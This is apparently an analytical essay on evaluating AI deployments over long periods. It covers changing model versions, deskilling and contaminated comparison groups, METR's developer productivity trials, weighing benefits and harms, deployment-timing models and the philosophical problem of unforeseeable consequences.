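Studies of chatbots and wellbeing have also been short. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, mention week-long research in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), one of the longer randomised studies, lasted four weeks. Nearly a thousand people used a chatbot daily, and they were randomly assigned to type or speak to it and to have different kinds of conversations.

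People who used the chatbot more ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But the researchers didn't randomise how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use. Everyone in the study had a chatbot, so the results can show how different kinds compare but not whether having one is better than having none.

A few weeks may also be too short. A companion that comforts someone tonight could leave them with fewer friends in two years, or could give them the confidence to make some. Denton and colleagues find support for both possibilities, citing work in which companions reduced chronic loneliness among people who already had moderate social networks, and other work in which long use led to emotional dependence. To distinguish these outcomes, researchers would need to run a trial for a year or more and persuade a randomly chosen group to avoid chatbots throughout.

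### When the treatment is a series of versions

The Kenyan trial of AI Consult tested GPT-4o in 2025, and its results appeared in 2026. A clinic that installs a similar tool after reading them will almost certainly use a different model, and will replace that model before long.

So far, each person has had two possible outcomes, one with the system and one without it. If the system changes, the outcome at time t depends on everything used up to then:

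Yₜ(Z₁, Z₂, …, Zₜ)

Here Z₁ is the version in use in the first period, Z₂ is the version in the second, and so on, and 0 means no system. Even with two versions and 12 monthly periods, there are three options each month and 3¹² = 531,441 possible histories, and a trial can compare only a few of them.

The order of the versions matters because people carry habits from one to the next. This table gives invented figures for a hospital alert. Version A produces many false alarms, and version B is much better.

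| First year | Second year | Deaths per 1,000 patients in the second year |
|---|---|---|
| **No alert** | No alert | 50 |
| **Version A** | Version A | 49 |
| **No alert** | Version B | 44 |
| **Version A** | Version B | 47 |
| **Version A** | No alert | 52 |

In hospitals that have never had an alert, version B prevents six deaths per 1,000 patients. But where staff have spent a year learning to ignore version A, upgrading to B prevents only two (49 − 47). A trial of B in new hospitals would therefore overstate the benefit of upgrading for existing users, even if the trial was otherwise perfect.

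The last row shows a loss of skill. Staff who relied on version A watch patients less closely than they used to, so after the hospital switches it off, two more patients per 1,000 die than if the hospital had never had an alert. The maths exams measured this kind of effect by comparing pupils who had used AI and then lost it with pupils who had never had it.

Switching a system off for a while to see what it contributes can therefore mislead. In this example, deaths would rise from 49 to 52, and the hospital might conclude that version A was preventing three deaths per 1,000. Version A prevents only one compared with never having installed it. The other two deaths would come from the dependence it created. Comparing 49 with 52 is still right for a hospital deciding whether to switch off an existing alert, at least in the short run.

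Results about accuracy go out of date first. The Kenyan reviewers' high rating of the AI's advice applies to GPT-4o and is no guide to later models. How people use the advice should change more slowly. Officers in the trial seldom followed it in full, and they may be about as reluctant to follow a better model's advice if it appears on the same screen.

The maths studies give this idea some support. Bastani and colleagues used GPT-4, and Liu and colleagues used the much more capable GPT-5, yet both found that easy access to answers was followed by worse unaided work. GPT Base and GPT Tutor had the same underlying model, so the difference between them came from their instructions and design. A school could give a newer model similar instructions and reasonably expect a similar benefit. But it should keep checking, since a supplier can change a chatbot's instructions as easily as its model.

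How carefully users check a system's work also depends on how accurate it is. Suppose an old model gives wrong advice in 5% of cases and users catch 60% of the errors, so 2% of cases go wrong. A new model errs in only 3% of cases, but users have come to trust it and catch just 20% of the errors. Now 2.4% of cases go wrong, so the results are worse even though the model is better. A finding about how people check a system's work may therefore also stop being true, particularly if it dates from when the system made enough mistakes to keep them alert.

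It makes sense to treat an old trial as good evidence about bottlenecks but poor evidence about the size of the benefit. If an alert failed because no nurse was free to respond, a more accurate alert will probably fail too. But if it failed because the model was often wrong, the result may already be obsolete.

### Comparison groups that lose or gain skill

The Polish colonoscopy study suggests that earlier trials could have reported a benefit from the software even if detection had fallen since before it was introduced. In the three months after the software arrived, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of people examined with it and 22.4% of those examined without it. A trial running in those months would have reported a gain of 2.9 percentage points. But before anyone had the software, the rate was 28.4%, so doctors using it were finding adenomas in a smaller share of people than they used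 to find unaided.

In The ASCO Post's *Routine AI Assistance May Lead to Loss of Skills in Endoscopists*, Yuichi Mori, the study's senior author, suggests that using AI may also have affected doctors in earlier trials. If so, the comparison groups in those trials received worse than ordinary care, and some of the software's apparent benefit came from doctors having become less skilled without it. Zhou considers this hard to support without checking whether the doctors doing unaided examinations in each trial had also used the software.

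The test at the US Veterans Health Administration largely avoids the problem, because its comparison facilities didn't have the software. Their detection rate hardly changed and the net gain was still 4.9 points, so loss of skill in the comparison group can't explain the whole benefit. It might explain part of the difference between this gain and the eight-point gain in the pooled trials, although the Veterans Health Administration's doctors also had higher detection rates to begin with and didn't necessarily switch the software on.

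A comparison group can also improve. In *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025), human tutors in UK classrooms supervised maths help drafted by LearnLM, Google's AI model for teaching. They approved the vast majority of its messages without edits. The researchers note that tutors may have picked up ideas from the AI and used them in sessions without it. Pupils in those sessions would then have received better teaching than usual, and the trial would have underestimated the AI's contribution.

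### When the comparison group uses AI anyway

People assigned to go without a system can often find a similar one for themselves. Write e for the effect of using AI on those who use it, a for the share of the AI group who do, and c for the share of the comparison group who do. If the effect is the same for everyone and all the tools work equally well, then

measured difference = (a − c) × e

Suppose that using AI raises a pupil's chance of passing a course by 10 percentage points, and that 80% of the AI group use it.

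| Comparison group using AI | Measured difference | Sample size needed |
|---|---|---|
| **0%** | 8 points | 1 × |
| **20%** | 6 points | 1.8 × |
| **40%** | 4 points | 4 × |
| **60%** | 2 points | 16 × |

The required sample size rises so quickly because it is inversely proportional to the square of the difference between the groups. A trial planned when hardly anyone had a chatbot could easily find "no significant effect" a few years later, even if AI still helped its users just as much.

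Researchers who know what share of each group used AI can recover the effect by dividing the difference in outcomes by the difference in usage. In the last row, 2 ÷ (0.80 − 0.60) = 10 points. This also makes the confidence interval five times as wide, so it doesn't restore the lost precision. The method also depends on pupils reporting their usage honestly, and they may not admit to using a chatbot they have agreed to avoid.

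Which estimate is right depends on the effect the evaluator wants to measure. A school deciding whether to pay for a chatbot when 60% of its pupils already use a free one should expect a gain of 2 points, and may well decide not to buy it. A government that wants to know whether chatbots are changing how much pupils learn needs the 10-point estimate.

### Developers who would not work without AI

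In software development, a comparison group can disappear altogether. METR (2026), a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, has twice tried to measure how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers. The developers listed tasks they were going to do anyway, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI.

In METR's first study, from February to June 2025, tasks took developers 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), though the developers believed AI had made them about 20% faster. METR started a second study in August with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more).

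METR considers these later estimates unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers declined to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. One said he avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take him 20. Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of those.

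A trial will understate the average time AI saves if developers withhold the tasks it speeds up most. Suppose a developer has 100 tasks that all take equally long by hand. AI cuts the time by 10% on 60 of them and by 60% on the other 40, an average saving of 30%. If the developer withholds half of the 40, the trial will show a saving of (60 × 10 + 20 × 60) ÷ 80 = 22.5%. If the developer withholds all 40, it will show 10%. Randomisation can't correct this, because it happens only after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit.

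METR therefore thinks its figures are probably a lower bound on the true speed-up. That is likely, although it is harder to tell whether other problems raised or lowered the figures. METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have put off some developers for reasons unrelated to AI. Developers who ran several AI agents at once couldn't say how long each task had taken. Some developers said the quality of their code, or how much testing and documentation they did, differed between tasks done with and without AI, so the finished work wasn't always comparable.

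The returning developers' results also show how quickly a finding can become outdated. In less than a year, the best estimate of AI's effect went from slowing developers down to speeding them up, on the same kind of work and with some of the same people. The 2025 slowdown is now evidence of little beyond how early-2025 tools performed. The gap between developers' perceived and measured speed may last longer.

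That gap makes it hard to replace the trial with a survey. When METR (2026) asked people how much AI had increased the value of their work, respondents estimated a factor of 1.3 for March 2025 and 2 for March 2026. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier gap. The estimate of 1.3 for early 2025 is also hard to reconcile with a trial that found a slowdown in the same months, though the survey covered different people and asked about value, not speed.

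In *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), METR also used a language model to read 5,305 coding-agent transcripts from seven staff members and estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The implied time savings ranged from about 1.5 times to 13 times. METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound and believes the true productivity gain is substantially lower. One reason to expect this is that people with an AI agent do tasks they would otherwise have skipped. If nobody would have spent ten hours on a task without AI, getting it done is worth less than ten hours of work.

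### Ways to keep a comparison, and what they cost

METR is considering shorter, more intensive experiments, perhaps with higher pay, so that developers will tolerate working without AI. It could also assign fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit but would be less like their real work. Randomising developers instead of tasks would remove much of the task selection, but even fewer people may agree to give up AI entirely, and the trial would be less precise.

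A lasting holdback group, like those online platforms keep, is the most direct way to learn about effects that take years. It needn't be large. With 100,000 people, holding back 5% gives a standard error about 2.3 times as large as an even split, while 95% of people get the system. But if the same doctors treat both groups, any change in their skills will affect both. To study loss of skill, an organisation has to hold back whole hospitals, or at least doctors, which leaves far fewer units to compare. It also has to keep the held-back doctors from using other AI tools, and decide in advance what evidence of benefit would lead it to end the holdback.

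Periodic unaided tests can detect a loss of skill without a permanent comparison group. A hospital could switch off its polyp software for a few randomly chosen days each quarter and track the detection rate. By the rule of thumb from the Kenyan trial, detecting a fall from 28.4% to 22.4% takes about 840 examinations in each period, so the test can monitor a large department but not an individual doctor. Some patients would also be worse off. If the software adds 4.9 percentage points to the detection rate, doctors doing 840 examinations without it will miss adenomas in about 41 more people than they would have with it.

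Testing doctors on recorded videos would avoid that drawback, though people may concentrate harder in a test than in ordinary work. For X-rays, doctors can record their own reading first, as in the LuAna trial. This takes some time, but it may also help to preserve the skill. Schools have the easiest task, because they can set exams without AI, and many already do. Any programme of unaided tests should begin before the software arrives, to provide a baseline.

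Keeping a log of versions takes far fewer resources. The log should include the instructions and settings as well as the model's name, because they mattered so much in the maths trial. A log alone can't separate the effects of a new version from those of everything else that happened on the day it arrived, but it becomes far more useful if the organisation updates sites in random order over a few weeks. Each update is then a small stepped-wedge trial. But some sites run an older version for longer, which would be unacceptable if the update fixed a dangerous fault.

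For a decision that will last for years, the best option may be to test a rule for updating the system. Researchers would randomise clinics to have either no system or whichever version a written rule selects, such as the newest model that passes a fixed set of safety tests. The treatment is then the rule, which can stay the same while the software changes. The result would also be closer to what a health ministry needs to know, since no ministry would buy a model and use it unchanged for five years.

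Such a trial can't easily show which version helped, and a favourable average could hide a harmful version in the second year unless the researchers also report results for each period. The benefit would partly reflect how fast models improved during those years. The comparison clinics need a written rule too, on whether staff may use their own chatbots. Sigerson and colleagues list evolving treatments among the open problems for online platforms, which run far more experiments than any health system. Researchers running the first trials of this kind will therefore have to work out some of the methods as they go.

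## Adding up benefits and harms, and deciding before the results are in

A deployment usually has several effects. A tool may prevent some deaths, cause some side effects, save staff time and cost money. To say whether it helped overall, someone has to put these effects on a common scale and add them up. Often they also have to decide whether to use the tool before anyone knows its slowest effects.

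### What a single figure hides

The *net benefit* of a deployment is the value of its good effects minus the value of its bad ones, compared with not having the system. With k outcomes,

net benefit = w₁E₁ + w₂E₂ + … + wₖEₖ

Each E is the effect on one outcome, and each w is how much a unit of that outcome matters. Studies estimate the effects, but the weights are value judgements, so a bigger trial can't settle them. A survey can show which weights patients would choose.

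Suppose software for finding a disease early saves the lives of eight 80-year-olds, who each live another eight years. It also leads doctors to treat 50 people aged 50 unnecessarily, and each has a mild side effect for their remaining 30 years. The table gives both the benefit and the harm in years of healthy life.

| How the effects count | Years gained | Years lost | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Side effect makes each year 5% worse** | 64 | 75 | −11 |
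| **The same, with later years discounted at 3%** | 56 | 49 | +7 |
| **Side effect makes each year 3% worse, no discounting** | 64 | 45 | +19 |

All three ways of counting are defensible, but the software comes out harmful in the first row and beneficial in the other two. The three colonoscopy panels had a similar problem, since they agreed on the estimates but disagreed on the recommendation.

*Discounting* means giving later effects less weight. At a yearly rate r, an effect t years away counts for 1/(1 + r)ᵗ as much as the same effect today. One reason to discount is that resources saved now can often do more good later. A reason not to is that pain in 30 years will hurt as much as pain today. The choice of rate matters most for delayed effects. Suppose a tool saves 30 lives this year but causes 60 deaths in 30 years because staff have lost skills. The tool does more good than harm at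 a rate of 3%, where the later deaths count as 25, but more harm than good at 1.5%, where they count as 38.

Costs belong in the sum too, because money spent on software can't pay for other care. Claxton, Palmer and colleagues (2012), in *Informing a decision framework for when NICE should recommend the use of health technologies*, include them in "net health effects". (NICE advises England's National Health Service, the NHS, on which treatments to use.) If £20,000 spent elsewhere buys a year of healthy life, software costing £1 million has to produce at least 50 such years, or the population loses health even if the software's users gain.

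The total also doesn't show who gains and who loses. In the table, all the gains go to people aged 80 and all the losses to people aged 50. Mondal and Bhardwaj would report each outcome separately for each group. They accept that a decision may need one weighted score, but they would leave it to the last step of reporting, because combining the outcomes conceals them. In their hypothetical example, a company considers a coding assistant for 5,000 engineers after the vendor reports that it speeds up work by 32%. Mondal and Bhardwaj would look separately at senior, junior and security engineers, managers, and the people who use the finished software. Schwartz and Waters also want evaluations to show who keeps benefiting and who takes on new risks, for instance whether a tool shifts liability onto frontline workers.

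Even when benefits and harms are reported separately, someone still has to weigh them against each other. A hospital that buys the software in the table has in effect decided that the eight deaths matter more than the 50 side effects. If it publishes the effects and the weights separately, people with other values can recalculate the total using their own weights.

### Three arguments about when to deploy

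An organisation with only early results can wait, or go ahead and watch what happens, or go ahead in a way that preserves a comparison. The argument for waiting is:

1. A system can improve early measures and still make people worse off.
2. Wide use is hard to reverse, and it makes the system's effects harder to study.
3. Deploying a harmful system would do more damage than delaying a good one.
4. So an organisation should show a benefit on final outcomes before wide use.

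The heart drugs that suppressed extra beats but increased deaths support the first premise, and Claxton and colleagues support the second. Once NICE approves a treatment, its manufacturer has less reason to pay for research, and doctors may think it unethical to randomise patients to go without it. NICE also can't credibly threaten to withdraw approval just because the manufacturer hasn't done the research it promised.

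Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, turn the worry about irreversibility into a model. Each sector of an economy can switch to a new technology whose output grows faster but which may lead to a disaster. Let μ be the probability that a disaster will ever come, λ the rate at which it would arrive, and η the chance that a sector could not then switch back. A planner should switch a sector over when

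current gain > μ × λ × η × (loss from being stuck with the technology)

If sectors can always switch back, η is zero and the planner should adopt the technology as soon as it is more productive. Irreversibility is therefore the only reason for caution in the model. Acemoglu and Lensman's example is language models in secondary schools, which may be impossible to remove even after it is clear that they harm learning.

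Every year without a disaster makes the planner more confident. If μ starts at 20% and λ is 10% a year, ten years without a disaster bring μ down to about 8%. It is therefore usually best to adopt the technology slowly at first and faster later. Faster growth in the technology's capabilities can also justify slower adoption, because the possible damage grows with them.

Critics of waiting can reply that final outcomes may never be measured. A trial of AI mammography that measured deaths would need millions of women, so requiring one would amount to a ban, and people would die for lack of a tool that worked. Defenders could sensibly accept the closest outcome a trial can feasibly measure, such as advanced cancers, but they would then be relying on a surrogate.

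The argument for deploying on early measures and monitoring starts from the cost of waiting:

1. Early results suggest that the system probably helps.
2. Some harms appear only in ordinary use, so waiting would not reveal them.
3. Monitoring will detect any serious harm, and the organisation will then withdraw the system.
4. So it should deploy now and monitor.

Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society learns about the danger at the same speed however few sectors adopt. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, assumes instead that harm shows up only in use, and that the chance of noticing it equals the share of possible users who have adopted. His model has two periods. Adoption brings a benefit b in each period, and also damage d if the technology is harmful, which has probability μ. The second period counts for δ times as much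 as the first. If adoption is reversible, adopting fully at the start is worth

b − μd + δ(1 − μ)b

The first two terms are the expected result of the first period. The last term is the benefit in the second period, when use continues only if the technology has proved harmless. With b = 1, d = 3 and δ = 0.9, full adoption is worthwhile if μ is below 0.49. Without any learning, μ would have to be below 0.33. So it can make sense to adopt a technology that looks harmful on average to find out whether it is harmful. The 2024 draft prints a higher threshold because of a sign error, but correcting it doesn't change this conclusion. If adoption is irreversible, a pessimistic planner may still want to start small in order to learn, while an optimistic one should slow down.

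Gans makes a good point about harms that laboratories can't reproduce, such as a social media algorithm that seems innocuous at first but changes behaviour once many people use it. But his third premise is weak for diffuse harms. In his model, full adoption reveals the truth with certainty. If people can detect a harm only by comparing users with non-users, though, the information they get depends on x(1 − x), where x is the share who have the system. It is greatest when half of them have it, falls to 19% of that maximum when 95% do, and is zero when everyone does. Most of the duties that regulators impose after release involve monitoring without a comparison, which suits a dosing program whose errors are quick and obvious.

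A staggered rollout tries to keep the early benefit without losing the comparison:

1. Nobody yet knows whether the system helps on balance.
2. Most organisations can't install it everywhere at once, so some people have to wait anyway.
3. Choosing who waits by lot costs little and gives a fair comparison, and a small holdback group extends the comparison to delayed effects.
4. So the organisation should randomise the order and keep a holdback group.

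The main ethical objection to a holdback group is that its members give up a probable benefit so that others can learn something, often without being asked. During the rollout, the organisation can reasonably answer that somebody has to wait and a lottery is a fair way to choose who. That defence no longer applies if the group still goes without after installation is complete elsewhere. The information gained then has to justify what the group gives up, and the organisation can estimate in advance whether it will.

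England's health service combines parts of the last two approaches. Under NICE's *Early-use HealthTech guidance assessments*, a committee decides whether the NHS can use a technology while researchers collect more evidence. Healthcare Management's *NICE conditionally recommends AI tools that spot warning signs of bowel cancer* reports that the NHS can use five colonoscopy programs this way for four years. Four years is long enough to measure polyps and extra examinations, but probably too short to show most of any effect on cancer.

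*NICE Evaluations of AI and Digital Technologies* (2026) found that the most common gap NICE classed as essential, at 56%, was in data on effectiveness, which either lacked a comparison with standard care or didn't follow people for long enough. Four more years of use will fill this gap only if some comparable patients go without the software. Claxton and colleagues' checklist for NICE therefore includes the question of whether the necessary research is still possible after approval. If it isn't, they say, restricting a treatment to research may be right even when it looks worth its cost.

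### A worked decision

Suppose a tool has probability p of saving 1,000 lives a year, and otherwise causes 1,500 deaths a year. A health system can use it for the next ten years, or withhold it for one year while a trial determines which is true, leaving nine years of use. This example counts every life equally, with no discounting, and leaves out the few people who use the tool in the trial.

If rollout is irreversible, the expected number of lives saved is:

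- going ahead at once: 10 × [1,000p − 1,500(1 − p)] = 25,000p − 15,000
- waiting for the trial: 9 × 1,000p = 9,000p

Going ahead is better only when 16,000p is more than 15,000, so p must exceed 0.9375. Someone who is 80% sure that the tool works should still wait, because waiting saves an expected 7,200 lives and going ahead saves 5,000. The *value of information* is the expected improvement from deciding after seeing the result. Here the trial has a 20% chance of preventing nine years of harm, which saves an expected 2,700 lives. The delay gives up the first year's expected benefit of 500 lives.

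The threshold is so high because a year's delay costs 1,000 lives if the tool works, while going ahead costs 15,000 if it doesn't. The odds that it works therefore have to be better than 15 to 1. More generally, going ahead is better when

p/(1 − p) > 1.5 × (years of harm if the tool is bad) ÷ (years of delay if it is good)

| Situation | Go ahead at once if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| **Irreversible rollout, one-year trial** | 0.94 |
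| **Irreversible, two-year trial** | 0.88 |
| **Irreversible, five-year trial** | 0.75 |
| **Irreversible, trial has a 50% chance of being inconclusive** | 0.89 |
| **Irreversible, tool obsolete after three years in total** | 0.82 |
| **Reversible, and use reveals the answer after a year** | 0.60 |
| **The same, but removing the tool takes two more years** | 0.82 |

Reversibility makes the biggest difference, but only if the health system learns something from using the tool. If everyone gets the tool at once and nobody can tell whether it is killing people, the threshold stays at 0.94 even if a manager could switch it off in a minute. *The option value of delay in health technology assessment* (2008) makes the related point that adopting a treatment while running a trial of it is less valuable when reversal is costly, because reversing is less often worthwhile and brings less benefit when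 it is.

A longer trial weakens the case for waiting, since people go without a possibly good tool for longer. This is a problem when effects are delayed, because the slowest outcomes need the longest trials. But if the rollout can be reversed, and using the tool would show whether it helps as quickly as a trial would, the threshold stays at 0.60 however long that takes.

An inconclusive trial is less valuable, so the threshold falls from 0.94 to 0.89. This assumes the health system then returns to its original estimate of p. If it instead treats "no significant difference" as failure and rejects the tool, the threshold falls to 0.73, because half the time the trial would lead it to discard a tool that probably works.

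The result is very different in Gans's case, where only wide use can show whether the tool helps. We would learn nothing by waiting, so the alternative to trying the tool is never using it. If the rollout can be reversed, a year's trial across the whole health system is worthwhile whenever p exceeds 0.13.

This table compares the three arguments using the same numbers. It gives the expected number of lives saved over ten years if p is 0.8, assuming that a 5% holdback group is large enough to settle the question in a year.

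| Policy | Reversible rollout | Irreversible rollout |
|---|---|---|
| **Nobody has the tool until the trial ends** | 7,200 | 7,200 |
| **Everyone has it, and monitoring detects any harm after a year** | 7,700 | 5,000 |
| **Everyone has it, and monitoring misses the harm** | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| **95% have it, and 5% are held back for a year** | 7,675 | 5,110 |

With a reversible rollout, holding back 5% leads to an expected 25 more deaths than perfect monitoring, but 2,675 fewer than monitoring that misses the harm. Monitoring alone is better only if it has more than a 99% chance of detecting the harm. With an irreversible rollout, the health system would learn of the problem from the holdback group too late to help most people, so it should wait for the trial.

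### Effects that nobody can foresee

The worked decision stops after ten years and counts only lives. Three kinds of effect can be missing from such a sum, and they call for different responses:

- *Unmeasured* effects are ones that researchers could have recorded but didn't, such as quality of life in the Pennsylvania cancer trial. The remedy is to measure them next time.
- Effects that are *unmeasurable in practice* would take an impossibly large or long study, as with breast cancer deaths under AI reading. Models and surrogates can give a rough estimate.
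- *Unforeseeable* effects are ones that no evidence available at the time connects with one choice rather than another.

The philosopher James Lenman argued in 2000 that unforeseeable effects refute consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* summarize his argument as follows. Many of our actions affect which people will later exist, so they have vast consequences that nobody can trace, and those we can foresee are a tiny part of the total. If rightness depends on the total, we can hardly ever know whether an act was right, even in the case of Hitler's starting the Holocaust. But we do know that this was wrong, so consequentialism must be false.

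Greaves (2016) thinks the problem affects almost every moral theory, because any plausible one gives consequences some weight. In an example from *Cluelessness*, someone helps an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes when some of them conceive a child, and so which child they have. Everything that child does, and all its effects, are then consequences of the help.

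Such effects don't fade with time, because the number of people affected grows with each generation. We also can't expect them to cancel out. If 10,000 independent effects are each worth +1 or −1 with equal chance, the total will on average be about 80 away from zero, and this distance grows with the square root of the number of effects. Greaves concludes that we can't know which of two acts will turn out better.

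She proposes judging acts by their *expected* value instead, which weights each possible outcome by its probability. For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which not helping her does. The two stories deserve equal probability, so they cancel out, and the foreseeable benefit to the old lady gives helping the higher expected value.

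Lenman objects that this relies on a *principle of indifference*, which gives equal probability to possibilities when we have no reason to favour any of them. The principle can give contradictory probabilities. If we know only that a book's cover is a single colour, the chance that it is red seems to be one half if the options are "red" and "not red", but one in ten if we list ten colours. Greaves replies that this refutes only an unrestricted version of the principle. We rightly use some version of it for a coin we know nothing about.

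Other replies are less ambitious. Mason (2004), in *Consequentialism and the Principle of Indifference*, argues that we can't defend the principle independently, but that we need it to make practical decisions, whatever our moral theory. Dorsey (2012), in *Consequentialism, metaphysical realism and the argument from cluelessness*, compares Lenman's argument with scepticism about knowledge, which few people take as proof that there is no external world. The MIT notes add that a life doesn't become less valuable because other lives are also at stake.

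Greaves's reply to Lenman is convincing for cases like the old lady, but she identifies a harder problem, which she calls *complex cluelessness*. It arises when we have some reasons to think that one act will have systematically better long-run effects, other reasons to think the opposite, and no clear way to weigh them. Her example is giving money for bednets that protect children from malaria. Saving children's lives probably changes the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population would be good and that it would be bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

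One way to describe this situation is with *imprecise credences*, a range of probabilities instead of a single one. In the worked decision with irreversible rollout, someone whose evidence supports any p from 0.80 to 0.97 has no definite answer, because waiting is better at the lower values and going ahead is better at the higher ones. Greaves tentatively suggests that it may then be indeterminate which choice is permissible, which would explain why such decisions feel uncomfortable.

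She is unsure how much this matters, since choosing a job or deciding whether to have children has the same structure, and most people manage to make those choices. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that her distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse. Even so, some evidence is still useful under complex cluelessness. A trial that narrowed p to between 0.95 and 0.97 would settle the decision in the worked example, even though the decision's consequences in the 22nd century would remain unknown.

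### Matching the evidence to the claim

No developer can investigate every possible long-run effect. Li and colleagues propose that the amount of evidence required should depend on what the developer claims for the system and any plausible way it could cause harm. A tool for one isolated task would need much less testing than a chatbot that acts as a personal adviser for years. The chatbot's developer would need evidence about sustained use and would have to state which people, settings and lengths of time it covers.

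Asking for a plausible mechanism is a reasonable way to separate effects worth studying from those that are merely conceivable. An AI companion that always agrees with its user might make other people seem tiresome, which researchers can test, but they can't test whether it will lead to a dictator in the 22nd century. Li and colleagues also point out that difficulty in measuring a harm is not evidence that the harm is absent.

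They think the main objection is that such research is expensive and could delay useful systems. They answer that evidence can build up in stages. Developers can test reversible safeguards while longer studies continue, and they don't have to rule out every possible harm before release. This resembles the reversible case in the worked decision and has the same weakness, which is that dependence on a chatbot may be much harder to reverse than a software setting.

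Long-term monitoring also reduces privacy, because someone may have to keep and analyse months of conversations to detect a harmful pattern. Li and colleagues therefore want the studies to require consent, limited data retention and secure access.

Developers also choose their own claims. A company could describe a general chatbot as a writing aid and so avoid the tests for a personal adviser, even if millions of people ask it about their marriages. It would be safer to base the requirement on how people use the system, and to raise it if their use changes.
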